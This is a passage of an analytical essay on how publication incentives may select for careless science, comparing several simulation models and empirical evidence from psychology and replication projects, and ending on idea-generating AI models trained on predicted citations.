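Replication can be used to punish labs, but it also helps readers decide what to believe. McElreath and Smaldino had modelled this second use a year earlier, in *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery* (2015). Their model gives every published claim a tally, the number of published positive results minus the number of published negative ones, and calculates how likely a claim with a given tally is to be true. Methods don't evolve in this model, so it shows what replication can do when the quality of research stays fixed.

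Replication gradually sorts the claims. Tallies of true claims tend to rise, because most studies of them are positive, and tallies of false claims tend to fall. McElreath and Smaldino compare this to chromatography, in which a solvent carries the pigments in a mixture along a strip of paper at different speeds and so separates them. The sorting works even if replications have less statistical power than the original studies, as long as a true claim's tally is more likely to rise than fall.

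How quickly replication works depends on the quality of the methods. In an optimistic scenario, with a base rate of 0.1, a power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, most claims with one successful replication are true. In a pessimistic scenario, the power is 0.6, the false-positive rate is 0.1, and many negative results and replications go unpublished. When the base rate is low, a claim in this scenario needs a tally of five or more to be more likely true than false. Smaldino's article for SPSP gives this as a reason, separate from incentives, why replication isn't enough.

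The table applies the same reasoning to replication in the 2016 model as effort falls. It gives the chance that a claim is true after one, two or three positive results and no negative ones, assuming that the base rate is 0.1, the power is 0.8 and journals publish every test of the claim after the original.

| Positive results in a row | All from labs with effort 75 | All from labs with effort 15 | All from labs with effort 1 |
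|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original finding) | 64% | 31% | 12% |
| 2 | 97% | 64% | 14% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 88% | 16% |

When labs make the minimum effort, a claim needs thirteen positive results in a row to be more likely true than false. A failed replication isn't decisive either. A claim with one positive and one negative result, both from careful labs with an effort of 75, still has a 27% chance of being true.

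McElreath and Smaldino also found that the replication rate has very little effect on how far readers can trust a claim with a given tally. With more replication, more claims reach a high tally, but a tally of three is about equally strong evidence whether replication is common or rare. The false-positive rate and the base rate matter most. This limits what a rule requiring more replication could achieve in a field whose methods are getting worse, because the replications get worse too.

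### The coding error and the corrected result

At the end of their 2015 paper, McElreath and Smaldino worried that a research environment without replication might select for practices that inflate false positives. In 2016 they tested whether replication would prevent this by running simulations in which the replication rate could evolve. In the published results, the rate rose slowly to about 8% while effort collapsed. They concluded that selection favoured replication weakly, but that careless work on new hypotheses soon brought greater rewards.

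Kohrt and colleagues rebuilt the model and reproduced the original results when power or effort evolved and when replication rates were fixed, as well as the distributions of points in the simplified model. They got a different result only when effort and replication evolved together. When they compared the two programs, they found that the original kept every lab at the initial replication rate, 1% of its studies, throughout the run. The rate a lab inherited could mutate, but it had no effect on what the lab did or how many points it earned.

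The slow rise to 8% was an artefact. The rate started at 1% and the program doesn't let it go below zero, so it had more room to rise than to fall, and random changes pushed the average up. Kohrt and colleagues confirmed this by putting the error into their own program, which then reproduced the original graph. They doubt that an ordinary code review would have caught the error.

In the corrected runs, the replication rate climbs to nearly 100% after about 730,000 steps and then falls again. Meanwhile, effort sinks towards the minimum and the false-positive rate rises to the same 0.67 as before. The runs take longer than the original million steps to reach these final values.

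The points explain both the rise and the fall of replication. A replication always earns half a point. A study of a new hypothesis earns a point only if it is positive, which happens 12.5% of the time at an effort of 75, so at first a replication earns four times as much on average. New research earns more only when careless methods make more than half of new studies positive, which by the model's formulas happens when effort drops just below 4. After that, labs that test new hypotheses outcompete labs that replicate.

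Effort keeps falling even when nearly every study is a replication, because journals publish every replication and a careless one takes less time. A lab that only replicates earns 1.6 times as many points at an effort of 1 as at an effort of 75. Selection therefore favored low-effort replications, and Kohrt and colleagues conclude that effort fell at first because replication rose.

The original conclusion, that letting replication evolve can't prevent the decline in effort, therefore still holds, but for a different reason. In the corrected model, replication catches on completely for a while, rather than being too unrewarding to spread, but labs earn the reward whether or not they do it well. Raising the reward wouldn't help. If a replication earned 0.7 points instead of 0.5, it would earn more than new research even at the minimum effort, so labs would probably go on replicating indefinitely,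 but they would still have no reason to do it carefully.

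## Do other models of publication incentives reach the same result?

In most other models of scientific careers, rewarding publications also makes findings less reliable, though the models differ on which part of a lab's methods gets worse. The main exception is a model in which careful methods can survive because labs can work to find better hypotheses.

The models also differ in how methods change. The review *The Cultural Evolution of Science* (Wu, O'Connor and Smaldino, 2022) separates models of individual choice from models of selection, such as the 2016 model.

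### Why a career-minded scientist would run small studies

*Current Incentives for Scientists Lead to Underpowered Studies with Erroneous Conclusions* (Higginson and Munafò, 2016) models individual choice. It adapts a method that biologists use to find which behaviour would leave an animal with the most offspring, and calculates which research strategy would do most for a scientist's career. The model has no labs that compete, close or train students. Higginson and Munafò allow that scientists may arrive at the best strategy unconsciously, and selection among labs might produce the same strategy, but they calculate only which strategy is best, not how scientists come to adopt it.

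The scientist can collect 2,000 data points and has two decisions to make. One is how to divide them between exploratory studies, which look for new effects, and confirmatory studies, which check published ones. The other is how large to make each exploratory study. (Confirmatory studies have a fixed sample size of 120.) Setting up any study costs as much as collecting 20 data points. One in five exploratory hypotheses is true, and the false-positive rate is always 5%. Journals publish exploratory studies only if the result is significant, but may publish confirmatory studies either way, and they prefer larger samples. The value of the scientist's publications is

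value = γN<sub>E</sub> + 1 − e<sup>−φ(N<sub>E</sub> + N<sub>C</sub>)</sup>

where N<sub>E</sub> and N<sub>C</sub> are the numbers of exploratory and confirmatory papers. (Here e is the mathematical constant, not effort.) γ is the bonus for each novel finding, and φ determines how quickly additional papers lose their value. A high φ represents a hiring committee that looks only at a candidate's best few papers.

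When both γ and φ are high, which Higginson and Munafò consider typical of current incentives, the best strategy is to use most of the data for exploratory studies with only 10–40% power. About half of the resulting papers reach the wrong conclusion.

A rough calculation shows why small studies do best. Suppose the scientist does only exploratory studies, each comparing two equal groups, and the true effects have the model's default size (a correlation of 0.21). The power figures below come from the standard formula, which may differ slightly from the one in Higginson and Munafò's program.

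| People per group | Power | Studies run | Papers published | True findings | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 25% | 36 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 44% |
| 86 | 80% | 10 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 20% |

The 36 small studies yield a third more papers than the ten large ones but slightly fewer true findings. A false hypothesis has a 5% chance of passing the test at any sample size, so running more studies produces more false positives. Higginson and Munafò found that the best sample size would be four times as large if false positives didn't help the scientist's career.

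The scientist in the table runs 3.4 times as many studies by using small samples, whereas a lab in the 2016 model can speed up by at most 1.6 times. This is why Higginson and Munafò's model predicts low statistical power and the 2016 model does not.

The result also bears on Gelman's doubt that careers depend on the number of papers. In Higginson and Munafò's model, the scientist's behavior is worst for science when a few novel findings count for a lot and further papers add little. However, the model gives a bonus for any novel finding, whereas Gelman had in mind a paper's impact, which might depend partly on whether it holds up.

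Counting more of a scientist's papers and giving novelty less weight shifts effort towards confirmatory work but does little to improve exploratory studies. In one example, the best power for those studies rises only from about 15% to 20%. Journals can improve them more by demanding larger samples or a lower false-positive rate, but if the standards are too strict, hardly anyone looks for new effects.

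### Races to publish first

Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021), in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, also found that samples shrink, but through selection. Their simulated scientists investigate the same questions as others, and whoever publishes first gets most of the credit. A larger sample gives a study more power but takes longer to collect, which raises the risk that someone else publishes first. Each new generation tends to copy the sample sizes of successful scientists. Over many generations, rewarding priority led to smaller samples and less reliable research, and fiercer competition made this worse.

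Two reforms helped. One was scoop protection, a policy at some journals of publishing findings that a competitor has already published. The other was raising the fixed amount of work needed to start a study, for example by requiring scientists to register their plans in advance. With Higginson and Munafò's settings, if starting a study takes as many resources as collecting 200 data points instead of 20, a scientist who tests 86 people per group publishes about 1.6 times as many papers as one who tests 18.

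Larger rewards for negative results made samples smaller, whereas in the 2016 model, publishing negative results takes away most of the careless labs' advantage. The models differ in how cutting corners affects the results. A careless lab in the 2016 model gets more positive results, so rewarding negative ones helps its careful competitors. A lab that tests too few people but keeps to the 5% threshold gets more negative results, many of them because it missed true effects. If journals treated negative exploratory results like positive ones in Higginson and Munafò's example, the small studies' advantage would grow from 1.3 times as many papers to 3 times as many. So whether rewarding negative results helps depends on how labs cut corners.

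In *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, his account of the project, Tiokhin quotes a reviewer who found the main results "a bit inevitable given the assumptions of the model". This is fair about the shrinking samples, because if large samples take time and the first to publish gets the credit, it is hard to see what else could happen. But the effect of rewarding negative results surprised the researchers.

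### When funders pay for output

*Modelling science trustworthiness under publish or perish pressure* (Grimes, Bauch and Ioannidis, 2018) divides scientists into three groups whose behaviour never changes. The diligent group starts with 65% of the funding and submits 5% of its false positives. The careless group starts with 33% and submits 10% of its false positives. The unethical group starts with 2% and behaves like the diligent group, except that it also fabricates or manipulates some results. In each funding cycle, funders divide the money according to how much each group published in top journals in the previous cycle. These journals have a fixed number of slots and give 90% of them to positive results.

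This is a form of selection, because groups that publish more get more money and no group adopts new methods. Unlike the 2016 model, this one includes deliberate fraud and has no students who inherit a lab's habits.

The careless and unethical groups' advantages are small but compound from one cycle to the next. With the default settings, the careless group publishes about 4% more per unit of funding than the diligent group, and the unethical group about 25% more. The careless group submits 17% more positive results than the diligent group in a field where four in five initial positive results are false, but only about 1% more in a field where one in five is false. Published research therefore became much less trustworthy in the first kind of field than in the second.

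Grimes and colleagues also found that published science became more trustworthy when budgets grew and less trustworthy when they were cut, which they attribute to competition for funding. Their equations suggest a simpler reason, which is that new money goes to the three groups in their original proportions, whatever they have published, so 65% of it goes to diligent scientists. The size of the budget has no other effect on which group gains. The finding is therefore better evidence about awarding grants without regard to output than about how large budgets should be.

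Trust was highest when journals ignored whether a result was positive or negative. All three groups in the model produce negative results at the same rate, so publishing those results reduces the advantage that the careless and unethical groups get from their extra false results. By the model's formulas, the careless group's advantage falls from about 4% to 1%, and the unethical group's from about 25% to 7%.

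Journals can distort the literature even when all scientists use the same methods. In *Publish or Perish*, Mancoridis, Sumers and Griffiths (2024) simulated ten scientists who repeatedly sample thirty options to learn how often each one succeeds. The simulated journals publish a fifth of the reports they receive. The more weight the journals gave to surprising or positive reports, the further the published success rates were from the true ones. Weighting reports by the amount of data behind them made little difference. This supports Smaldino and McElreath's untested suggestion that rewarding surprise would also spread false findings, though the simulated scientists don't compete for survival and their methods never change.

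### Can competition for publications favour careful labs?

All these models treat the supply of hypotheses as given. Stewart and Plotkin dropped that assumption. They point out that researchers also put effort into reading the literature and developing theory, which help them discard unlikely hypotheses before testing them. In their model, the chance that a lab's hypothesis is true depends on its effort (e):

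P(true) = (b<sub>0</sub> + b<sub>1</sub>(e − 1)) / e

At the minimum effort of 1, the lab draws its hypotheses from a weak pool, in which a share b<sub>0</sub> are true. As its effort rises, the chance that a hypothesis is true approaches b<sub>1</sub>, the share in a strong pool. An effort of 2 raises the chance halfway from b<sub>0</sub> to b<sub>1</sub>, and an effort of 10 raises it nine-tenths of the way.

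They also changed how testing works. Each lab has an *efficacy* (V), which measures how powerful its techniques are, and its power and false-positive rate depend on both efficacy and effort. Higher efficacy always brings more positive results, so it evolves to its maximum of 1. The false-positive rate is then

α = (1 + (θ − 1)e) / (θ(1 + (θ − 1)(e − 1)))

A lab that makes the minimum effort confirms every hypothesis, so its false-positive rate, α, is 1. With more effort, α falls towards 1/θ, the lowest rate that the field's techniques allow. Effort also makes labs more conservative, so they miss some true effects, and it slows their output, as in the 2016 model. The only direct advantage of effort is better hypotheses.

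Stewart and Plotkin simulated 100 labs competing to publish positive results, without replication. When all hypotheses came from a single pool, whether weak (1% true) or strong (25% true), effort collapsed and labs ended up confirming every hypothesis they tested. When labs could use effort to move from the weak pool towards the strong one, effort rose and the false-positive rate stayed close to its minimum.

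### Why free access to better hypotheses does not help

The table shows why labs do better science when they have to work for good hypotheses than when they get them without effort. It uses Stewart and Plotkin's two pools and a minimum false-positive rate of 4%, as in their simulations, and assumes that effort slows output, as in the 2016 model. To keep the arithmetic simple, it also assumes that careful labs never miss a true effect, which slightly favours them.

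| Effort (e) | False-positive rate | Chance that a hypothesis is true, if labs must work for it | Papers per step, if labs must work for it | Papers per step, with free access to the strong pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 8% | 13% | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 7 | 5% | 22% | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 4% | 25% | 0.18 | 0.19 |

With free access to good hypotheses, a lab always publishes more if it makes less effort, so selection pushes effort down to the minimum from any starting point. When labs have to work for good hypotheses, output falls at first as effort rises, then climbs to a small peak at an effort of about 7. A lab near the peak that cuts its effort slightly gets worse hypotheses, and its tests are still careful enough to reject most of the false ones, so it publishes less. Selection therefore keeps effort near the peak.

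The peak is only a local one, because a lab that dropped straight from an effort of 7 to an effort of 1 would publish nearly five times as much. Stewart and Plotkin's mathematical analysis considers only small changes in a lab's methods. Under such changes, a field can settle into a stable state of either high or minimal effort, depending on where it starts. For many parameter settings, most starting points lead to the high-effort state, but a few labs that dropped to minimal effort in a single step could pull the field out of it.

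The high-effort state exists only if the strong pool is sufficiently better than the weak one and careful tests can reject most false hypotheses. If 1% of hypotheses in the weak pool and 25% in the strong pool are true, and there is no replication, the lowest achievable false-positive rate must be no higher than about 8%. If half the hypotheses in the strong pool are true, it can be above 10%. A little replication relaxes the requirement further. In one set of simulations, science was careful with a 10% replication rate and careless without replication. But very common replication can pull a careful field back towards minimal effort because, as in the 2016 model, careless replications earn as much as careful ones.

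Stewart and Plotkin draw four rules from this:

1. Develop a robust theoretical framework, so that labs can tell strong hypotheses from weak ones by working at it.
2. Don't rely on replication alone. It can support theory but not replace it.
3. Different fields have different needs. Better methods can make up for mediocre theory, up to a point, and the reverse.
4. Bad science is always a danger, because confirming everything with minimal effort is likely to be a stable state in every field.

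The first rule is the most original and the hardest to act on, because universities and funders can pay for replication but nobody can mandate good theory.

### What this means for anyone who supplies ideas

The 2016 model keeps the base rate fixed, but theorists, funders and AI idea generators can change it through the ideas they supply.

Stewart and Plotkin's model suggests that competing for positive results can improve the choice of hypotheses as well as corrupt the tests. A supplier with no influence over how others test its ideas can get more positive results only by proposing hypotheses that are more likely to pass. If the tests are sound, these will mostly be true, though they may be true because they are trivial, which the model doesn't penalise.

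However, better ideas don't make the people who test them more careful. In the simulation where labs could draw good hypotheses from the strong pool without effort, they still ended up confirming every hypothesis. The resulting literature was 75% false instead of 99% false because 25% of the hypotheses were true to begin with. A generator that gave every lab better ideas without effort would put the field in much the same position.

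Rewards can also change how ambitious the ideas are. Wu and colleagues describe a 2019 model by O'Connor in which some labs choose safe projects that usually succeed and others choose risky ones that rarely succeed but bring larger rewards when they do. Selection can favour the risky labs, because the few that succeed become the most successful labs and many others copy them. But selection favours the safe labs if risky successes are hard to repeat, because the labs that copy a successful one may not succeed themselves.

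### Which assumptions change the outcome?

| Model | What labs control | What earns the reward | How methods spread | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaldino and McElreath | Power or effort | Positive results | Selection | False positives become common |
| Higginson and Munafò | Sample size, and the mix of new and confirmatory work | Papers, with a bonus for novelty | Individual choice | Power of 10–40% |
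| Tiokhin and colleagues | Sample size | Publishing first | Selection | Samples shrink |
| Grimes and colleagues | Nothing (each group's habits are fixed) | Papers in top journals | Selection through funding | Published results become less trustworthy |
| Stewart and Plotkin | Efficacy and effort, which also improves hypotheses | Positive results | Selection | Careful or careless, depending on the starting point |

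The first four models give the same result because in all of them careful work puts a lab at a disadvantage and brings too little benefit to make up for it. In Stewart and Plotkin's model, the benefit is better hypotheses, but their hopeful result also depends on how they model testing. When they reverted to the 2016 formulas for testing, careless science took over even though labs could still choose their hypotheses. Efficacy rose to its maximum, where the 2016 formulas give a false-positive rate of 100% whatever the lab's effort. Stewart and Plotkin call this a pathology of the older formulas, since no real field is in that position.

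Holding power at 0.8, as Smaldino and McElreath did in their experiment with effort, avoids the pathology but still leaves careful labs publishing less. By the 2016 formulas, a lab that could choose between the same two pools would publish 0.67 papers per step at an effort of 1 and only 0.31 at an effort of 10. A little care achieves much more in Stewart and Plotkin's model, where raising effort from 1 to 2 cuts the false-positive rate from 100% to 8%, than in the 2016 model, where it cuts the rate only from 67% to 57%. Good theory protects a field only if precautions that take little effort already catch most errors, because otherwise labs gain too much by skipping precautions.

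Stewart and Plotkin also use a single number for effort, so a lab that works hard on theory automatically tests carefully too. If labs could set the two separately, the high-effort state would disappear. Under the model's formulas, a lab that kept its good hypotheses but made the minimum effort in testing would confirm all of them and publish at least four times as much as its careful rivals. Its effort on theory would then be wasted, since weak hypotheses would pass just as easily. For labs that get their hypotheses from somebody else, finding good ideas and testing them are separate from the start.

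## Has human science followed the prediction?

Nobody seems to have recorded the steady loss of rigour that Smaldino and McElreath's model produces. Studies in the social and behavioural sciences were too small for about fifty years, but their size didn't change much over that time. In psychology, studies have grown considerably since about 2015. The evidence for the model's premises is uneven, and there is hardly any for one of them.

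### Fifty years of low statistical power

Smaldino and McElreath supported their argument with a survey of statistical power. Two earlier analyses had gathered 25 reviews of power in published research from 1960 to 1984. Smaldino and McElreath searched the papers that cite the better known of the two and found 19 more reviews, extending the record to 2011.

"The natural selection of bad science" looked at the power to detect a small effect, d = 0.2, meaning that the averages of two groups differ by a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). The mean power across the 44 reviews was 0.24, so a typical study would miss such an effect about three times out of four. By the standard formula, a study comparing two groups has this power with about 80 people per group, and would need about 390 per group to reach the conventional 0.8.

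Statistical power showed no trend over time (R² = 0.00097, so the year explained about 0.1% of the variation). Jacob Cohen had published the first widely cited plea for more powerful studies in 1962, so researchers had nearly half a century to respond. Smaldino and McElreath treat the lack of response as a rough test of a conflict of interest, in which the field benefits from large studies but the individual researcher has to supply the resources for them.

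The survey is good evidence that a well-known problem persisted, but weaker evidence that nothing changed, because 44 points with this R² are compatible with a true correlation between about −0.3 and 0.3. The reviews also cover different fields and journals at different times. Power to detect a fixed effect depends mostly on sample size, so the survey provides little evidence about p-hacking or other careless analysis, which count as low effort in the model.

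The model predicts falling effort, but at its published settings the fall would be too small to see between 1960 and 2011, so the survey's finding of flat statistical power doesn't count against it. If a lab lasts thirty years, those five decades correspond to about 170 steps of the simulation, and fewer than two of the labs born in that time would differ from their parent in effort.

The flat trend in statistical power isn't evidence for the model either. It would look the same if researchers kept their samples small because participants are expensive, or because nobody had taught them to calculate power. Smaldino and McElreath describe their empirical evidence as persuasive but "not conclusive", and give this as a reason for building the model.

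### Do hiring committees reward publication counts?

In their 2019 paper, Smaldino and colleagues collected other signs, besides the CNRS figures, that new recruits have been publishing more. Zou and colleagues found that psychologists who became assistant professors in the US and Canada between 2010 and 2015 had 14 publications on average, compared with fewer than seven for first-year postdocs. Pennycook and Thompson found that new assistant professors of cognitive psychology in Canada averaged 10 publications in 2006–2011 and 28 by 2016.

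Rising averages don't prove that committees select on publication counts. Proof would require comparing the people who got posts with similar people who didn't. First-year postdocs are a poor comparison group because they have had less time to publish. The closest to a proper comparison is a study of more than 25,000 biomedical scientists. Those who succeeded published substantially more, and in higher-impact journals, than those who left academia.

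That study can't show whether committees cared about the number of papers, the journals or the scientists' ability. This matters less for the evolutionary argument, because selection doesn't depend on the committees' reasons. There is also plenty of room for selection, since universities award about five PhDs in anthropology for each new tenure-track post, and the ratio in the biomedical sciences is similar.

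Smaldino and McElreath cite evidence that graduates of a few elite universities fill most new tenure-track posts. These universities typically publish a great deal, so the effects of prestige and publication count on hiring are hard to separate. Even so, the premise that hiring rewards publication is the best supported of those about careers.

### Do students inherit their supervisors' methods?

Smaldino and McElreath assert that researchers' methods resemble their supervisors', but don't measure the resemblance. The claim is plausible, since supervisors do most of the practical training in many fields, but the argument depends on how strong the resemblance is and how long it lasts.

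A test of whether students keep their supervisors' methods would compare the sample sizes and analyses of former students with those of their supervisors, several years after the students left. It would also have to control for subject matter. Someone who trained in a brain-imaging lab will probably go on scanning small numbers of people because scanning is expensive, whatever the supervisor's attitude to rigour. If students mostly take their standards from journals and later colleagues, selection among labs would affect research methods much less.

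### Do careless labs publish more?

In the model they do, because they work faster and get more of the positive results that journals prefer.

There is good evidence that journals prefer positive results. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) comes from SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that studies how far published claims can be trusted. The SCORE researchers extracted every outcome they could identify from 200 papers, and 2,747 of the 3,066 outcomes (89.6%) were statistically significant. With a power of 0.8, only 80% of results would be positive even if every hypothesis were true. So many negative results must be missing from these papers, unless the tests were much more powerful than usual or much too lenient.

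Registered reports provide a second kind of evidence. A journal reviews the plan of a study before the researchers carry it out, then publishes the study whatever the result, provided they followed the plan. Smaldino and colleagues cite Allen and Mehler's finding that registered reports contain far more negative results than the general literature. Researchers may choose this format for hypotheses they already doubt, so removing publication bias may not explain all of the difference.

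It is less clear that careless labs publish more, and the most relevant study found the opposite. In *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023) trained a machine learning model on the text of studies that other researchers had already tried to replicate, then used it to estimate how likely 14,126 papers from six leading psychology journals were to replicate. According to Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Researchers Navigate the “Replication Crisis”* (2023), the model's predictions were about 75% accurate, as good as those of a prediction market in which many experts pool their forecasts. The average paper had an estimated 42% chance of replicating. Authors with more publications and more citations tended to have higher scores, whereas the 2016 model implies that the most prolific labs should be the least reliable.

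However, a paper's score may reflect something other than its reliability. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, found duplicate papers in the training data and showed that the predictions correlated with language style, which doesn't cause a study to replicate. Prolific authors may write in a way the model associates with success. The sample is also limited to six top journals, so it would miss any weaker papers the same authors published elsewhere.

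Publication counts also grow with age, whereas the evolutionary argument is about how fast researchers publish. Kellogg Insight reports that the estimates did not depend on whether the first author was a newcomer or a senior scholar. If so, age doesn't explain the result, and it is stronger evidence against Smaldino and McElreath than it first appears. It is still only weak evidence, given the doubts about the measure.

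### Stronger results in psychology since the replication crisis

In the early 2010s, psychologists found that many well-known results in their field did not hold up when other researchers repeated the studies, a problem they call the replication crisis. For *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?*, Bogdan (2025) extracted p-values from 240,355 psychology articles published between 2004 and 2024 and calculated the share of significant p-values that were "fragile", meaning between 0.01 and 0.05. This share fell from 32% before the crisis to just over 26% in 2024, and it fell in every branch of psychology.

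Sample sizes grew over the same period. In the Association for Psychological Science's *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*, Bogdan writes that the median sample in social psychology was between 80 and 100 people for most of 2004–2014 and has since risen to about 250. Samples in cognitive, developmental and clinical psychology are 50–100% larger than they were a decade ago. *False Positive Psychology?*, a preprint that uses a different method to study one psychology journal, also found strong selection bias, which has declined since 2015 as samples grew.

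Bogdan points out that 26% is about what one would expect from studies with 80% power, which is true if the hypotheses are true. Free Range Stats' *Power and 'fragile' p-values* (2025) explains that, in general, the share of significant results that should be fragile varies, and the standard formula for a two-sided test shows what it depends on.

| What the studies test | Share of significant p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 |
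|---|---|
| True hypotheses, power 0.8 | 26% |
| True hypotheses, power 0.5 | 46% |
| True hypotheses, power 0.24 | 61% |
| False hypotheses | 80% |
| One true hypothesis in ten, power 0.8 | 46% |

The last row describes the careful laboratory in the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses. Even before the crisis, psychology articles had fewer fragile results than that laboratory would. Perhaps far more than one in ten hypotheses in psychology are true. But Bogdan's program collected every p-value it could find in the text of the results sections, about 17 per article, and some of these probably came from routine checks whose outcome nobody doubted. The fall in fragile results is more informative than their level, and the most likely reason for the fall is larger samples.

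Fragility is also only a rough guide to whether an individual article will replicate. When Bogdan tested it against 113 replication attempts, it predicted the outcome correctly 64% of the time.

### Have the rewards changed too?

Bogdan also found that recent articles with very few fragile results received about 22% more citations than those where most results were fragile. Leading journals used to publish slightly weaker results than other journals, but now publish slightly stronger ones. If journals and readers reward strong evidence, careful researchers are at less of a disadvantage than in the 2016 model.

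University rankings show the opposite pattern. The share of fragile results tends to be about 3.5 percentage points higher in articles from the top-ranked university than in articles from the one ranked 1,000th, a gap more than half the size of the improvement since before the crisis. Differences in topic and method explain about two-thirds of the gap. Highly ranked universities do more research on patients, hormones and the brain, where large samples are expensive. The gap is still worrying if elite universities train most future professors, because selection would then favour the places with weaker evidence. If selection were driving the gap, it might have widened over time, but it hasn't detectably done so since 2004. Wu, Yang and Uzzi found no relationship between a university's prestige and their estimates of replicability.

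It is hard to say which reforms led to the larger samples. Journals introduced registered reports, and psychologists increasingly preregistered their studies, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. About 40% of empirical articles in six leading psychology journals included a preregistration in 2024, according to the preprint *A Methodological Metamorphosis*. Bogdan cautions that some researchers never make their preregistrations public and that many open-science practices are spreading slowly.

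Online recruitment platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk became popular at around the same time and made it much easier to find participants. In the model's terms, effort now takes less time, because a lab can run a larger study more quickly. A field could improve in this way without changing what it rewards. Unlike registered reports, which remove most of the motive for p-hacking, the platforms do nothing to prevent it.

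### What large replication projects found

Replication projects test the findings themselves, so they come closer than p-values to measuring how much of a literature is false. In the largest recent one, published in April 2026, the SCORE researchers tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers that appeared in 54 social-science journals between 2009 and 2018. They got a statistically significant result in the same direction for 55% of the claims, or 49% of the papers when each paper counted equally. The median effect size, measured as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

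A failed replication does not prove that the original finding was false. The typical replication had more than 99% power to detect an effect of the original size, but less power to detect a much smaller one. The success rate also depends on the definition of success, and ranged from 29% to 75% across the 13 definitions the researchers tried.

Suppose for simplicity that half of the original positive findings were true. To infer from this how careful the labs were, we would need to know the base rate, which nobody does. The table shows three combinations that would each produce this result, using the 2016 model's formulas with a power of 0.8.

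| Share of tested hypotheses that are true | False-positive rate | Effort in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 17 | 5% | 75 |
| 1 in 10 | 9% | 40 |
| 5 in 11 | 67% | 1 |

A replication rate of about one half is compatible with both the first row, where labs are as careful as they were at the start of the simulation, and the last row, where their care has fallen to the minimum. Replication projects therefore can't show how far methods have decayed without an estimate of how many of the tested hypotheses were true.

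A change in the replication rate over time would be more useful evidence. The SCORE researchers found no significant effect of publication year (P = 0.14), but their sample was too small to rule out a moderate one. If half of the 164 papers came from the first five years and half from the last five, the project would have had a good chance of detecting a difference in success rates only if it was about 20 percentage points or more. The most recent papers are from 2018, only a few years after samples in psychology began to grow, so the results provide little evidence about whether the reforms worked.

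### How well supported is the mechanism?

Psychologists changed their methods faster than lab turnover can easily explain. If a lab lasts thirty years, about a third of labs close in a decade, but the median sample size in social psychology more than doubled in about that time. Established researchers must have contributed much of the increase by using larger samples. Smaldino and McElreath expected that copying successful colleagues would only speed up the decline in methods. Psychologists seem to have copied better habits as well, at least in sample size.

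This happened even though hiring seems to have changed little. A 2020 post on the replicability blog Replication Index, *The Lost Decades in Psychological Science*, complained that graduate students still needed a long list of original articles to compete for jobs. Psychology's recent history suggests that influences the 2016 model leaves out, such as the esteem of colleagues, can be strong.

The natural selection of bad science is a plausible mechanism, but nobody has directly observed it. Some of its conditions hold, since academic careers favour productive researchers and journals favour positive results. But there is little evidence on whether careless researchers are more productive, and if anything it suggests they are less so. That students inherit their lab's methods is still an assumption. To test the mechanism properly, somebody would have to record the methods of many labs, count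 their papers, and find out which of their students got permanent posts and how those students now do research. Until then, it will be difficult to distinguish selection from the simpler explanation that researchers notice what gets published and adjust their methods.

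## Is training an AI on outcomes the same process?

Selection among human labs would take a generation or more to observe. Developers of idea generators now deliberately run a faster version of the process when they train a model on the citations its ideas seem likely to earn. This training closely resembles the selection in Smaldino and McElreath's model, and nearly the same equation describes both. The two processes also differ in important ways, and those differences don't all have the same effect.

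### Two idea generators trained on citations

Tong and colleagues released their preprint in March 2026 and revised it that summer. They started with 2.1 million papers posted to the preprint server arXiv by the end of 2024, and paired papers from the same narrow field and about the same time. They kept a pair only if one paper had at least eight more citations than the other and the gap was at least 30% of the more-cited paper's total. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics.

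They used the pairs to train a judge, a language model that reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, reasons about them and predicts which has more citations. A correct prediction earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The table gives the results for a small judge with 4 billion parameters, which later served as the reward model. An answer counted as correct only if the judge picked the right paper whichever came first, so random guessing would score about 25%.

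| What the judge had to predict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Which paper had more citations (papers up to 2024) | 58% | 77% |
| Which paper had more citations (2025 papers) | 65% | 81% |
| Which conference submission got higher review scores | 65% | 79% |
| Which paper got more online attention | 71% | 83% |
| Which biology preprint had more citations | 53% | 56% |

The judge learned something about which papers do well, and the gains persisted when both papers in a pair came from the same computer science professor. But it learned very little that helps in biology, which was not in its training data.

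Tong and colleagues then trained the generator using 4,000 highly cited papers from the first seven months of 2025. For each paper, the generator proposed eight follow-ups, each with a title and an abstract. The judge compared each proposal with the other seven, and the proposal's reward was the share of comparisons it won.

To test the result, they had the trained and untrained versions of the generator each propose an idea for 200 further papers, and asked three other language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) which idea was better. The larger generator, with 30 billion parameters, won 81.5% of the time after training. When they repeated the training with a judge that hadn't been trained on the citation data, the generator still won 73.0% of the time. With no improvement it would have won about half the time, so most of the gain came from optimising for an ordinary language model's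 predictions of what will be cited, and about a quarter came from the citation data.

Another weakness of the test is that the three models predicted which abstract would get more citations, the same question the judge had answered during training. The 81.5% therefore shows that the generator learned to write abstracts that language models expect to get more citations. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of the ideas.

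Kale and colleagues worried that a judge of this kind picks up superficial cues, such as how an abstract words its results or whether the topic is popular. In a preprint dated September 2026, they tried to avoid this by scoring an idea together with the research goal it is meant to serve. They had a language model extract a goal and a description of the idea, but not the results, from each of about 100,000 computer science papers from 2010–2024. They then sorted the papers into five categories by citations per year, with the lowest below about a third of a citation and the highest at 40 or more.

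The training had three steps:

1. They trained a reward model on half of the papers to predict an idea's category from the goal and the idea.
2. They trained the generator on the other half to write the paper's real idea when given only its goal.
3. They had the generator write four ideas for each goal, scored them with the reward model on a scale from 0 to 5, and adjusted the generator towards the ideas that scored best.

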